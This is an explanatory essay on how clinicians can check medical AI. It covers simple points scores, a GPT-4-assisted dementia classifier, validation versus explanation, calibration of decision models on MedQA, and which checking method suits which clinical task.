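Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, illustrate the attraction with an invented score for patients with chest pain:

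score = 1.0 × (abnormal ECG) + 1.0 × (raised troponin) + 0.5 × (age over 65) − 1.0 × (clear non-cardiac cause)

Each item in brackets is 1 if true and 0 if not. A score of 2 or more sends the patient to a cardiologist the same day. In the example, a patient over 65 with an abnormal ECG scores 1.5 while waiting for a result for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. When the result comes back raised, the score becomes 2.5 and the patient goes to cardiology for a reason everyone involved can see.

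The clinic in the example then tries a chatbot. A physician asks what would happen if only the troponin result changed, and the chatbot replies that it depends on the overall picture. This reply may be medically sound, but it makes no specific claim that the physician can check.

The score's faults are just as easy to see. It treats a missing troponin result as normal. The first three items add up to 2.5 at most, so anyone marked as having a clear non-cardiac cause scores 1.5 or less and can never qualify, even with an abnormal ECG and a raised troponin. A hospital committee could spot both problems by reading one line, but it could not find equivalent faults in a language model that way.

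Researchers disagree about how far the argument extends. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes that complex models often perform better than simple ones, but that some researchers see no necessary conflict between accuracy and built-in explainability. Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for data already arranged in meaningful columns. Much of a patient's history is in free text, such as discharge summaries, which a points score cannot take as input.

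A doctor can follow every step of a simple model's calculation and still have no medical reason to believe the result. Kashyap, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting explainable dementia types with LLM-aided feature engineering*, trained a simple model on the words and short phrases in hospital notes. The terms that counted most towards Alzheimer's disease included "he", "the patient" and "cxr", short for chest X-ray.

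### Letting a language model read and a simple formula decide

Kashyap and colleagues then combined the two kinds of model. GPT-4 listed possible findings from the dementia chapter of a medical textbook, and the researchers edited the list down to 254 findings, such as "The patient exhibits poor memory". GPT-4 read the discharge summaries from 7,450 hospital admissions and marked each finding as yes, no or uncertain. Finally, logistic regression, a formula that adds up a learned weight for each finding, chose among Alzheimer's disease, vascular dementia, another dementia and no dementia.

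| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Findings extracted by GPT-4, then logistic regression | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression on words and phrases | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 choosing the diagnosis itself | 0.48 |

The comparison with GPT-4 is less impressive than it looks. About 47% of the admissions were in the "no dementia" group, so a program that always gave that answer would have scored nearly as well as GPT-4. The formula also learned from thousands of labelled cases, while GPT-4 had none. The hybrid did beat a simple word-based model, but this doesn't show that hybrids beat a well-prepared language model.

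Anyone can inspect the formula, but its inputs come from GPT-4. The researchers checked GPT-4's extraction of ten findings in 20 notes each. It was right 86% of the time overall, but only 50% for forgetfulness. In one note, it took "Pt did not know her home medications" as evidence that the patient was forgetful, although many people with a good memory can't list their medications. If the ten findings were typical, GPT-4 would make about 36 mistakes among the 254 entries for each patient. Some would matter, because the absence of forgetfulness was among the ten strongest signs of vascular dementia in the formula.

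GPT-4 can also make part of the diagnosis while extracting the findings. The most influential finding for both Alzheimer's disease and vascular dementia was "memory loss that may be less prominent than in Alzheimer's disease". To mark that as yes or no, GPT-4 has to compare the patient with a typical Alzheimer's patient, which is close to making the diagnosis. That judgment then appears in the formula as if it were an observation.

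Even so, the hybrid is easier to check than a single opaque model. GPT-4 had to supply supporting sentences whenever it marked a finding as yes or uncertain, so a doctor could have caught the mistake about home medications. It supplied none when it marked a finding as no, which makes omissions much harder to notice. For example, it missed the likely low energy of a 74-year-old with a high fever, nausea and vomiting. The formula is also too long to work through by hand, with 254 findings and four possible diagnoses. A hospital would do better with ten findings it has tested thoroughly, if the loss of accuracy is small.

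The spironolactone decision barely needs a hybrid because the potassium level, kidney function and current drugs are already structured data that a simple rule can use directly. The pharmacist's outdated line could not affect such a rule, but a useful note that the blood sample was damaged would also have no effect unless someone had added a field for it.

### Is it enough that the model works?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that, in medicine, a system's accuracy should matter more than whether anyone can explain it. *“Just” accuracy?* quotes his observation that "decisions that are atheoretic, associationist, and opaque are commonplace in medicine". For example, doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder because trials show that it works, although nobody fully understands how.

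A good explanation can also be a poor guide to what helps patients. In the 1980s, doctors gave drugs such as flecainide to people who had survived a heart attack, because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats that were linked to sudden death. The reasoning was plausible, but the drugs increased deaths, and it took the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial to show this.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued that explanation methods can give a rough idea of how a model behaves in general but are unreliable for justifying a decision about one patient. They recommended thorough validation instead, which means testing the model on cases outside its training data, including patients from other places.

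This is a strong position, given how unfaithful many explanations are. A hospital that had to choose between a fluent justification and a good trial should choose the trial. But the comparison with lithium has several weaknesses.

Developers often replace the model behind an assistant, whereas lithium does not change. A trial of one version is weak evidence about the next, so the hospital would have to repeat at least some of its tests after every update. It would also have to vary the wording of its questions, since PSF-Med found that chest X-ray models can change their answers when someone rephrases a question.

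Rare cases are hard to test. Suppose an assistant reviews the drugs of 1,000 patients, only 20 of whom take both spironolactone and ramipril, and it gets all 20 right. If its true error rate for such patients were 14%, it would have about a 5% chance of a perfect result (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The test therefore can't rule out a 14% error rate for this group, however well the assistant does across all 1,000 patients.

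Real patients and records also differ from those in tests. *Beyond MedQA* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) notes that exam questions give the model precise information, while a doctor often starts with an incomplete history and has to decide what to ask. Models do much worse on the same cases when they must gather the information themselves. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues) also cautions that nearly perfect scores on licensing exams don't necessarily carry over to real settings. An assistant that copies pharmacists' suggestions would do well at a hospital where those suggestions are current, but fail at one where staff copy old notes forward.

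Trials of lithium also report averages, but a doctor can usually say why an individual patient is getting it, measure the level in the patient's blood and watch for side effects. In *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, Chan (2023) argues that doctors who can't explain a decision give less effective and less respectful care, even if the model is reliable. Chan would accept opaque models only for patients in desperate situations, or as a "co-pilot" whose output the doctor can confirm independently. The first exception is odd, because the sickest patients may have the most to lose from an error. The second is more convincing, and doctors could use an assistant with good citations in this way.

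Some decisions also call for reasons because people may dispute them. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that fairness requires explainability when AI helps to allocate scarce medical resources. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* looks at disputes over withdrawing treatment, which often arise because families don't know whether doctors think the treatment can't work or are rationing it, and a more accurate prediction of survival would not tell them.

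Relying on tests is also difficult in practice because few good ones exist. Babu, Nehemiah and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support*, found early pilots but few randomised trials of decision support based on language models. They conclude that the evidence does not support routine use of these systems without a clinician's supervision. London's argument justifies using lithium because the trials exist, but it doesn't yet justify using most medical assistants.

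### Knowing when to doubt the answer

A model would be safer if it could indicate which of its answers are likely to be wrong. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of 100 answers it gives with a probability of 0.9, about 90 should be correct. If only 70 are, the model is overconfident.

Besides being calibrated, a model's probabilities need to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. A model that is right 88% of the time and gives every answer a probability of 0.88 is perfectly calibrated, but doctors can't use its probabilities to decide which answers to check.

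A model can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for a small group of patients. For example, it might give each of 100 answers a probability of 0.9 and get 90 right. If ten of those answers concern patients with kidney disease and only five are right, the model's accuracy is 50% for those patients and 94% (85 of 90) for the rest. The probability of 0.9 is then badly wrong for patients with kidney disease.

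Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, provide some of the most recent evidence. In October 2026, they gave 1,273 MedQA questions to 13 decision models, which are built to choose between fixed options and return a probability for each. Two of them show how misleading a high probability can be. These are the answers to which each model gave a probability of at least 0.90:

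| | JEV | Solar Decide |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 877 | 1,017 |
| Average probability | 0.982 | 0.979 |
| Actually correct | 98.29% | 89.18% |

JEV's probabilities were accurate, but Solar Decide made 110 errors when its probabilities implied about 21. A doctor who saw "98%" next to an answer could not have told which kind of model it came from.

With a model like JEV, the probabilities could save a lot of work. It answered 149 questions wrongly, and only 15 of those wrong answers had a probability of 0.90 or more. If people reviewed only the 396 answers with a probability below 0.90, they would see 134 of the 149 errors while checking less than a third of the questions. This would work only if they recognised the errors.

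JEV's probabilities also varied between runs. Over three runs, the probability of its chosen answer stayed exactly the same for only 45% of questions. The changes were small on average, but Freyer and colleagues point out that an answer could get 0.89 in one run and 0.91 in the next. With a threshold of 0.90, only the first would go to a person for review.

When a general assistant writes "I am 90% sure", it is generating text, and the number may have no more connection to the model's calculation than its written reasons do. Babu and colleagues describe the calibration of general language models in clinical use as variable, and Agnoli and colleagues cite research showing that language models tend to be overconfident. Freyer and colleagues did not test stated confidence, and four-option exam questions leave out much of the uncertainty in real cases. A hospital should ignore statements of confidence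 until it has compared them with results from its own patients.

### Which substitute suits which task?

The choice depends mainly on whether someone can check the output in time, and on what happens if nobody notices a mistake.

| Task | Most suitable substitute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a note or finding a past result | Links to the exact place in the record | A link can't reveal what the draft left out |
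| Answering a question about a guideline | Quotations that support each claim | The guideline may not fit the patient |
| Estimating risk from recorded measurements | A short points score | Ignores anything without a field |
| Sorting patients by findings in their notes | A hybrid with a supporting sentence for each finding | Missed findings have no sentence to check |
| Checking many prescriptions for known dangers | Fixed rules, or a tested model that sends doubtful cases to a pharmacist | Confident errors get through |
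| Choosing between two reasonable treatments | Sources for both options, with the doctor deciding | The model may favour one for a hidden reason |
| Withdrawing treatment or refusing care | None of them alone | People are owed reasons that someone will defend |

Drafting a note is the easiest case. The doctor who saw the patient can compare the draft with what happened and correct it before signing, so it rarely matters why the model chose one phrase over another.

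Emergency triage is much harder, because a nurse has no time to open a source or weigh an argument. Decision models are fast enough for it (JEV typically answered in a third of a second), and Freyer and colleagues suggest triage as a possible use. But even the best of the 13 got only 89% of the exam questions right, compared with 97% for the best general language model. Each exam question also gave four options to choose from, which a real case would not.

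A short score is the better starting point for triage, since the nurse can see which fact decided the result and correct it if it is wrong. A hospital could run a tested model alongside the score and let it move patients up the queue but never down. A mistake by the model would then lead to an unnecessary early assessment or make others wait longer, but it could not lower the priority that the score gave a patient with a heart attack.
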